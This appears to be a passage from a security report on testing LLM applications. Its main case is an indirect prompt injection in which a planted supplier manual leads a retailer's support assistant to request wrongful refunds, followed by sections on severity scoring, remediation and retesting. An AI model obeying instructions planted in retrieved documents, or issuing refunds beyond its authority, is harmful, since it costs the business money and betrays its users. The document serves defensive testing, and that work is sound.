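All these records come from tests that clients chose to pay for. Companies may be more likely to commission an AI test for a system that worries them, such as one that can issue refunds. That alone could make AI findings look more dangerous than findings from routine annual web tests. The scope also limits what testers can record, so a class of attack that no client asks them to test will seem rare.

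Testers tend to report what they know how to find. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that few empirical studies examine how penetration testers work. Interviews suggest that testers see similar insecure configurations from job to job, form a hypothesis about the network and choose their attacks accordingly. This is efficient on a familiar kind of website, but it could lead an experienced web tester to spend nine days on the retailer's login page and one afternoon on its chat window. In Cobalt's January survey, 23% of leaders named lack of tester expertise as a top challenge.

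Severity scales differ too. Edgescan's score is proprietary, so its "high" need not match Cobalt's. The choice of scale can also change how testers rank on the same findings. Two of the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study each had 13 valid findings, but one scored 64 for severity and 21.8 for technical complexity, while the other scored 44 and 67.4. Severity ratings are especially uncertain for prompt injection, because the same kind of injection might make an assistant output a harmless word or issue a refund, depending on its tools.

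The most serious gap is that neither firm's statistics count what its testers missed. The detection rate is:

detection rate = flaws found ÷ (flaws found + flaws missed)

Test records include only the flaws that testers found. If a firm's testers missed half of all prompt injections, its statistics would look the same as those of a firm that found all of them but tested half as many vulnerable systems.

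The retailer can estimate the missing number if it hires two testers who work separately. Suppose one finds eight flaws, the other finds nine, and five appear on both lists. The second tester found five of the first tester's eight, which suggests that each flaw had about a 5 in 8 chance of appearing on the second list. The estimated total is then:

8 × 9 ÷ 5 = 14.4

The two lists contain 12 distinct flaws, so about two more probably remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that when one tester finds a flaw, the other is no more likely to find it. Testers with similar training often find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than this estimate.

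A more direct method is to plant harmless flaws before the test and count how many the testers report. If they find seven of ten, the detection rate is 70%, although with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The planted flaws also need to resemble real ones, or the rate will not indicate how well the testers find real flaws.

### Incidents and bug bounties

Incidents in systems that testers had already examined would be good evidence of what tests miss, but published counts rarely include a system's testing history. In Cobalt's survey, about 19% of organizations had confirmed an AI incident, and 34% of those named prompt injection as a cause, or roughly 6% of all those surveyed. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that another 18% weren't sure whether they had had an incident. Neither these answers nor OWASP's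 low count of recorded injections shows whether the affected systems had been tested beforehand.

Outpost24 cites an exercise in which researchers at CodeWall used an AI agent against Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, and reached large amounts of sensitive data and system prompts within two hours. The account doesn't say what earlier tests of Lilli had covered, so we can't tell whether they missed the weaknesses the agent used. It seems more likely that testing missed weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because outside researchers reported three more zero-click attacks over a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Microsoft probably kept testing Copilot in the meantime, but it may have known of some weaknesses and not yet fixed them.

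Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, could also show what penetration testers miss. The most prominent comparison, Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026), promotes penetration testing as a service, which Cobalt sells. It ranks the two methods rather than counting the flaws that bounty hunters found after a penetration test. The retailer could collect that count by opening a bounty program soon after a test and checking each report against the test's scope.

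### Methods compared by attack class

The best comparison of methods on one application predates most LLM products. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Testers followed written test cases by hand, explored the application without a script, ran automated tools against it, and scanned its source code with other tools. The source-code tools found the most vulnerabilities, but unscripted exploration found more severe ones. Each technique found flaws that the other three missed.

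Four graduate students worked on the study for a combined 11 months full-time and 20 months part-time, and it also drew on the results of student assignments. That amount of work may explain why no equivalent study exists for language-model applications.

The table below therefore relies mostly on judgment. A result is "measured" if an experiment tested how much the method finds, "reported" if companies describe it from their own work, and "inferred" if it follows from what the method examines. The web test includes no adversarial prompts. The combined test includes the other three methods and an attempt to link their findings.

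| Attack class | Web test | Configuration review | Model red teaming | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web flaws, such as SQL injection | Sometimes found (measured) | Usually missed (inferred) | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (reported) |
| Excess permissions and stored keys in one cloud | Sometimes found (inferred) | Usually found (inferred) | Usually missed (inferred) | Usually found (inferred) |
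| Direct prompt injection | Usually missed (reported) | Usually missed (inferred) | Usually found (inferred) | Usually found (reported) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Usually missed (reported) | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (measured) | Sometimes found (inferred) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (reported) |
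| Excessive agency | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (reported) |
| Improper output handling | Sometimes found (inferred) | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (reported) |
| Unbounded consumption | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Sometimes found (reported) |
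| Attack path between clouds | Usually missed (inferred) | Usually missed (inferred) | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) |
| Weaker safeguards on a fallback model | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) | Usually missed (inferred) | Sometimes found (inferred) |

Only two of the table's 40 entries rest on measurements. Elder and colleagues' study supports the entry for ordinary web flaws, and the planted-instruction and competition results support the entry for indirect prompt injection, though only in simulated agents. The claim that web tests usually miss prompt injection rests on statements by companies that sell the alternative. It is very likely true, because a web test as the table defines it doesn't include checks for prompt injection.

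The first row gives buyers a reason not to replace their web test with model red teaming. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting together made up 29% of findings in Cobalt's 2024 AI tests. A red team that only sent prompts to the retailer's assistant could miss the outdated library on the retailer's web server.

### Systems on several clouds

None of these studies isolates language-model systems that span several clouds, and no published study seems to. Cobalt and Edgescan sort their results by type of test, industry or layer of the system, not by number of cloud providers. The last two rows of the table are therefore inferences from how such systems work.

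Evidence from single systems still applies to each part of a multi-cloud deployment. If testers often overlook indirect prompt injection in one simulated agent, there is no reason to expect them to find it more often when the documents are on Google Cloud. An attack path between clouds is probably harder to find than a flaw within one. As a hypothetical example, suppose one team reviews Azure, another reviews Google Cloud, and each has a 50% chance of noticing its half of a path. If the two chances are independent, the teams find both halves only 25% of the time, and someone still has to connect them. Whatever the actual probabilities, the chance of finding both halves can't be higher than the chance of finding the harder one.

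Even if Cobalt published data showing that companies with several clouds fix serious findings more slowly, the cause could be company size. Such companies are probably larger, and Cyentia Institute's 2025 summary found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to fix serious findings, while those with 100 or fewer took 27.

A fair study would need two copies of an application like the support assistant, one entirely on Azure and one spread over three clouds. Researchers would plant the same weaknesses in both, add some at the connections between providers, and give separate teams of testers the same number of days on each copy. Each copy would need many teams, because the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study differed so much from one another.

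## Rating, fixing and retesting findings

Suppose the testers' planted manual occasionally gets the support assistant to request wrongful refunds. In 250 conversations about kettles, the search returned the manual 100 times, and the model requested a refund in six of those cases. The retailer has to decide how serious this is, who should fix it and when to test again.

### Rating a finding that works some of the time

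Six successes in 250 conversations is a rate of 2.4%, or about one in 42. An attacker who typed the instruction into the chat at that rate would need about 42 attempts on average, all from accounts the retailer could suspend. With a planted manual, other customers make the attempts. At 2,000 kettle conversations a month, or about 67 a day, the chance of at least one wrongful refund request on the first day is:

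1 − 0.976^67 ≈ 80%

The attacker has done nothing since uploading the manual, so a rating needs to combine what the attack reaches, how many attempts it needs and who makes them, and what access the attacker must have. A workable rule is to start from the damage and lower the rating only if the access is hard to get or someone would probably stop the attacker before an attempt succeeded.

| Finding | What it reaches | Attempts needed | Access needed | Rating |
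|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted manual triggers refunds | Money, on many customers' orders | About 42, made by customers | A supplier's login | High |
| A chat message wins a second refund on the attacker's own order | Up to $50 per order | About 200, made by the attacker | Any customer's login | Medium, or Low if an alert stops the attacker after 20 |
| An order note makes the assistant say "Lima" | Nothing of value | One or two | Any customer's login | Low |

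The last finding is the most reliable and the least serious, although it gives the testers a channel to try with more harmful instructions.

### What CVSS makes of the refund chain

Most security teams rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of labels into a score from 0 to 10. The labels below are one reasonable way to describe the refund chain under CVSS 4.0.

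| What CVSS asks | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker act from? | Network | Suppliers upload manuals over the internet |
| Must the attacker defeat a security control? | No (low complexity) | Nobody checks the manuals |
| Does success depend on other conditions? | Yes (requirements present) | The search and the model must both cooperate |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | Low | A supplier's login |
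| Must a user do something? | Passive | A customer asks an ordinary question |
| What happens to the assistant? | Low harm to integrity | It requests refunds nobody wanted |
| What happens to connected systems? | Low harm to integrity | The payment system makes small wrongful payments |

These labels give a score of 2.1 (Low). If the testers decided that success did not depend on other conditions, the score would be 5.1 (Medium).

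That label is the closest thing in CVSS to a success rate. Sysdig says it covers exploits that may take many attempts, such as those that depend on a race condition, where two operations must happen in a particular order. But the label has only two values, so an attack that works one time in three can get the same score as one that works one time in 3,000. The score also leaves out who makes the attempts, how much money the retailer loses in a month and whether anyone would notice.

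Part of the problem is that people often use only the base score. The standard, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), defines base metrics as qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, but a prompt injection finding can change with the next model update. Rapid7 (2023) notes that the base score measures severity, and that adding threat and environmental metrics brings the score much closer to measuring risk. Those metrics let the retailer record that attackers already use a technique or that payments matter more to it than to most companies, but not the 2.4%.

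Microsoft's severity scale for its own AI products would probably give the opposite answer. It rates prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on their behalf without any user interaction, and as Important if the user has to click. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, but sets no minimum success rate. Researchers called EchoLeak "zero-click" even though the victim had to ask Copilot a question. By that standard, a refund triggered by a question about kettles could count as Critical. The report should therefore give the measured success rate and the likely loss beside any score.

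### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, and Spektion, a security vendor, still describes that version as current in mid-2026. The formulas are:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

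AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Assessors score ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The support assistant might get 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language, unpredictable behavior and long-term memory. It might get 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context and its incomplete logs, and 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. The total is 5.5. The threat multiplier is 0.97 when someone has demonstrated the attack, and the mitigation factor is 1 when defenses are weak. So:

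uplift = 7.9 × 0.55 × 0.97 ≈ 4.2

AIVSS = 2.1 + 4.2 = 6.3

That is a Medium rating, which seems more accurate than Low. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises companies to constrain the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring more human oversight, because patching the technical flaw alone won't reduce the risk much.

AIVSS doesn't account for how often an attack works. Unpredictable behavior is one of its ten factors, and it would score 1 whether the model followed the planted instruction in 6% of conversations or 60%. The disputed CVSS label still matters, since starting from a CVSS score of 5.1 instead of 2.1 would give an AIVSS score of 7.7, or High.

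The uplift can also obscure differences between findings. If the assistant's factors are the same for every finding, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 10 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 5.3, so no unmitigated finding could be Low. Assessors can avoid this by scoring the factors separately for each finding, as OWASP does in its ten worked examples. But although the CVSS scores in those examples range from Low to Critical, the final scores are all High or Critical, with seven Critical. OWASP tells readers to treat scores in the same band as equal, so the system would do little to help a company rank those seven.

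### What the report has to record

So that the retailer's engineers can reproduce each finding, the report should carry over these details from the testers' notes:

| Item | Entry for the refund finding |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, not just the deployment's name |
| Provider route | Gateway to Azure, with failover off |
| Region | Where Azure processed the request |
| Guardrail settings | Which filters were on, and at what level |
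| Full context | System prompt, earlier turns, retrieved passages and tool descriptions, in order |
| Attempts | 250 conversations, 100 retrievals, 6 refund requests |
| Scorer | A script that reads the payment records, with its version |

The report also needs the date, the randomness setting and the version of the refund tool. If the testers chose the instruction because it did best among hundreds, luck probably raised its success rate during that search. They should measure the rate again in fresh conversations and report the new figure.

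Providers ask for similar details. Before paying a reward for a Copilot flaw, Microsoft has required clear steps that reproduce it on the latest, fully patched version. A tester who writes only "the assistant can be tricked into issuing refunds" would have trouble getting anyone inside or outside the company to act.

### One finding, four owners

The refund chain crosses several companies' systems, so no single team can fix all of it.

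| Owner | What it can change | Can the retailer require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application team | Make the refund tool check the order, and disable the tool once a conversation has retrieved an outside document | Yes |
| Cloud team | Let only the publishing process write to the document store, and turn on logs of reads and uploads | Yes |
| Cloud provider | Improve a filter that missed the instruction | No, but it can report the miss |
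| Model vendor | Train a later version to resist such instructions | No, but it can choose another model |

The providers expect the customer to do most of this work. AWS says in *Prompt injection security* that it secures Bedrock itself, but that customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison that David C of the NCSC considers dangerous. Its advice includes removing or escaping special characters, which would not stop an instruction written as an ordinary English sentence. AWS also recommends guardrails, minimal permissions and regular penetration tests, which are more useful here.

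The same split applies after an attack. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service and the customer responds to those on its own side.

The retailer should give each team its own task but put one person in charge of the whole finding. Otherwise the cloud team could lock the document store and close its task while other channels stayed open. The application team should go first, because its order check covers every channel.

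### Blocking a sentence or removing a permission

If testers find a sentence that gets a model to issue improper refunds, the quickest fix is to add that sentence to a list of blocked phrases. An attacker could still get the refunds by rewording it, but the finding looks closed because the original attack fails when the testers replay it.

A better fix removes the permission that allowed the damage. If the refund tool itself checks that the order belongs to the customer, no prompt wording will make it refund someone else's order.

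Three retests can distinguish these fixes. The testers replay the original attack, search for new wordings with the same budget as before, and send the wrongful refund request straight to the tool. Blocking a phrase stops the replayed attack but probably won't stop the reworded ones, and it has no effect on the direct request. The order check should stop all three, provided the testers count refunds paid rather than refunds the model requests.

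The retailer could mark a finding "fixed" only when the direct request fails, and "reduced" when an injection has only become harder. According to Cobalt's records, companies leave most serious AI findings open. A "reduced" category would at least separate the findings with some protection from those with none. Someone with authority over the refund budget should sign off on any remaining risk.

### When the flaw is in a provider's service

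If the testers find that a Bedrock guardrail ignores text in a certain format, the flaw may affect every customer who uses it. The testing contract should name who reports it, because the retailer's lawyers could easily use up AWS's 72-hour limit.

AWS promises a reply from a person within 24 hours and monthly updates. It asks researchers not to publish until it has addressed the flaw and, if necessary, told customers. If the flaw is in another company's product, such as a model sold on Bedrock, AWS passes the report to that company but shares the researcher's name only with permission. Microsoft asks testers to report flaws immediately through its research portal. Testers who accidentally reach someone else's data must stop, tell Microsoft, delete the data and mention the incident in the report.

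AWS rates reports with CVSS 3.1, while AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, so a tester may need to score the same flaw twice. Under version 3.1, an attack that needs several attempts counts as more complex, according to the Eclipse Foundation. A flaw in an AWS service with labels like those of the refund chain would score 3.0, or 4.1 if the assessor ignored the repeated attempts. Only the higher score would meet AWS's minimum of 4.0 for an entry in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, and the flaw would also have to meet other conditions.

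Companies also disagree about which prompt injections to accept as reports on their own products:

| Company | Accepts | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injection that steals another user's data or acts on their behalf | Extracting a system prompt |
| Google | Injection with a harmful effect, such as sending a victim's email summary to the attacker | Injections and jailbreaks that only affect content |
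| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent, at least half the time | Jailbreaks |
| AWS | Flaws in its own services | Injection into a customer's application, which it leaves to the customer |

Reports seem to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes prompt injections as out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists a prompt injection that unlocks a door as a qualifying flaw. Google probably judges a finding by its effect rather than by the technique used. Similarly, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company excludes jailbreaks because they typically affect only the user's own session.

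The 50% requirement comes from the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March. The requirement makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude an attack like the planted manual, which could produce 48 wrongful refund requests a month at a 2.4% success rate. A report rejected on these grounds may still describe a harmful flaw.

### When a result expires

Different changes to the system make different results out of date.

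| Change | Results that expire | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Injection and jailbreak success rates | Old attacks, then new ones |
| New tool | Conclusions about what an attacker can reach | Direct calls to every tool, then full attack chains |
| New data source | Results for indirect injection and document access | Planted markers and permission checks |
| New route, region or fallback | Results for filters, system prompt, logs and budgets | The harmless gateway tests |
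| New published attack | Clean results for that class | The new technique on each relevant channel |

OWASP likewise calls for reassessing a system after material changes to it or the threats against it, and at scheduled reviews. It also warns that combining components can create risks that aren't visible in any one of them. For example, the refund tool and the document store might each have passed a test before the retailer connected them through the assistant.

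Some test results stay valid longer than others. If code enforces the refund limit, a model update doesn't affect it. But a vendor can change a model without the retailer deploying anything, so the retailer can't rely on its own release calendar to schedule retests.

### A retest schedule

The retailer needs a small regression set, a fixed collection of tests that it runs at every change. The set should include each attack that has ever worked, a harmless marker for every channel and the 60 direct tool calls. Forty attacks, run ten times each with three model calls per run, require 1,200 calls. At the rates used earlier, those calls take half an hour and cost about $33.

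| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every change to code, prompts, tools, routes or guardrails | The regression set |
| A new model version | The regression set and a short adaptive search on the channels that can lead to refunds |
| After a fix | The three retests for that finding |
| Every three months | A full adaptive test, with people as well as software |

The full adaptive test would take 14,400 calls and cost about $400, plus the testers' time. The three-month interval is a matter of judgment. A company whose refund tool has refused every wrongful request might reasonably wait a year, but a company that adds a tool every month should not wait that long.

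The regression set can't replace the full test, because an attacker won't limit themselves to old attacks. It also misses small changes. If an attack that used to fail every time starts succeeding 2.4% of the time, running it ten times has only a 22% chance of catching the change.

Running the set every day would catch changes that the vendor doesn't announce, and would cost about $12,000 a year in model calls. False alarms could cost more. If each of the 40 attacks has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, at least one will do so on 33% of days, or about 120 days a year. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

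It is better to have software check the payment records and then rerun a suspicious attack 50 times than to require the attack to succeed twice before anyone looks. An attack that works 20% of the time is almost certain to succeed again in those 50 runs. Requiring two successes would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would also hide attacks that work occasionally.

Until AWS permits adversarial prompts on Bedrock, the daily set there can include only the harmless gateway tests.
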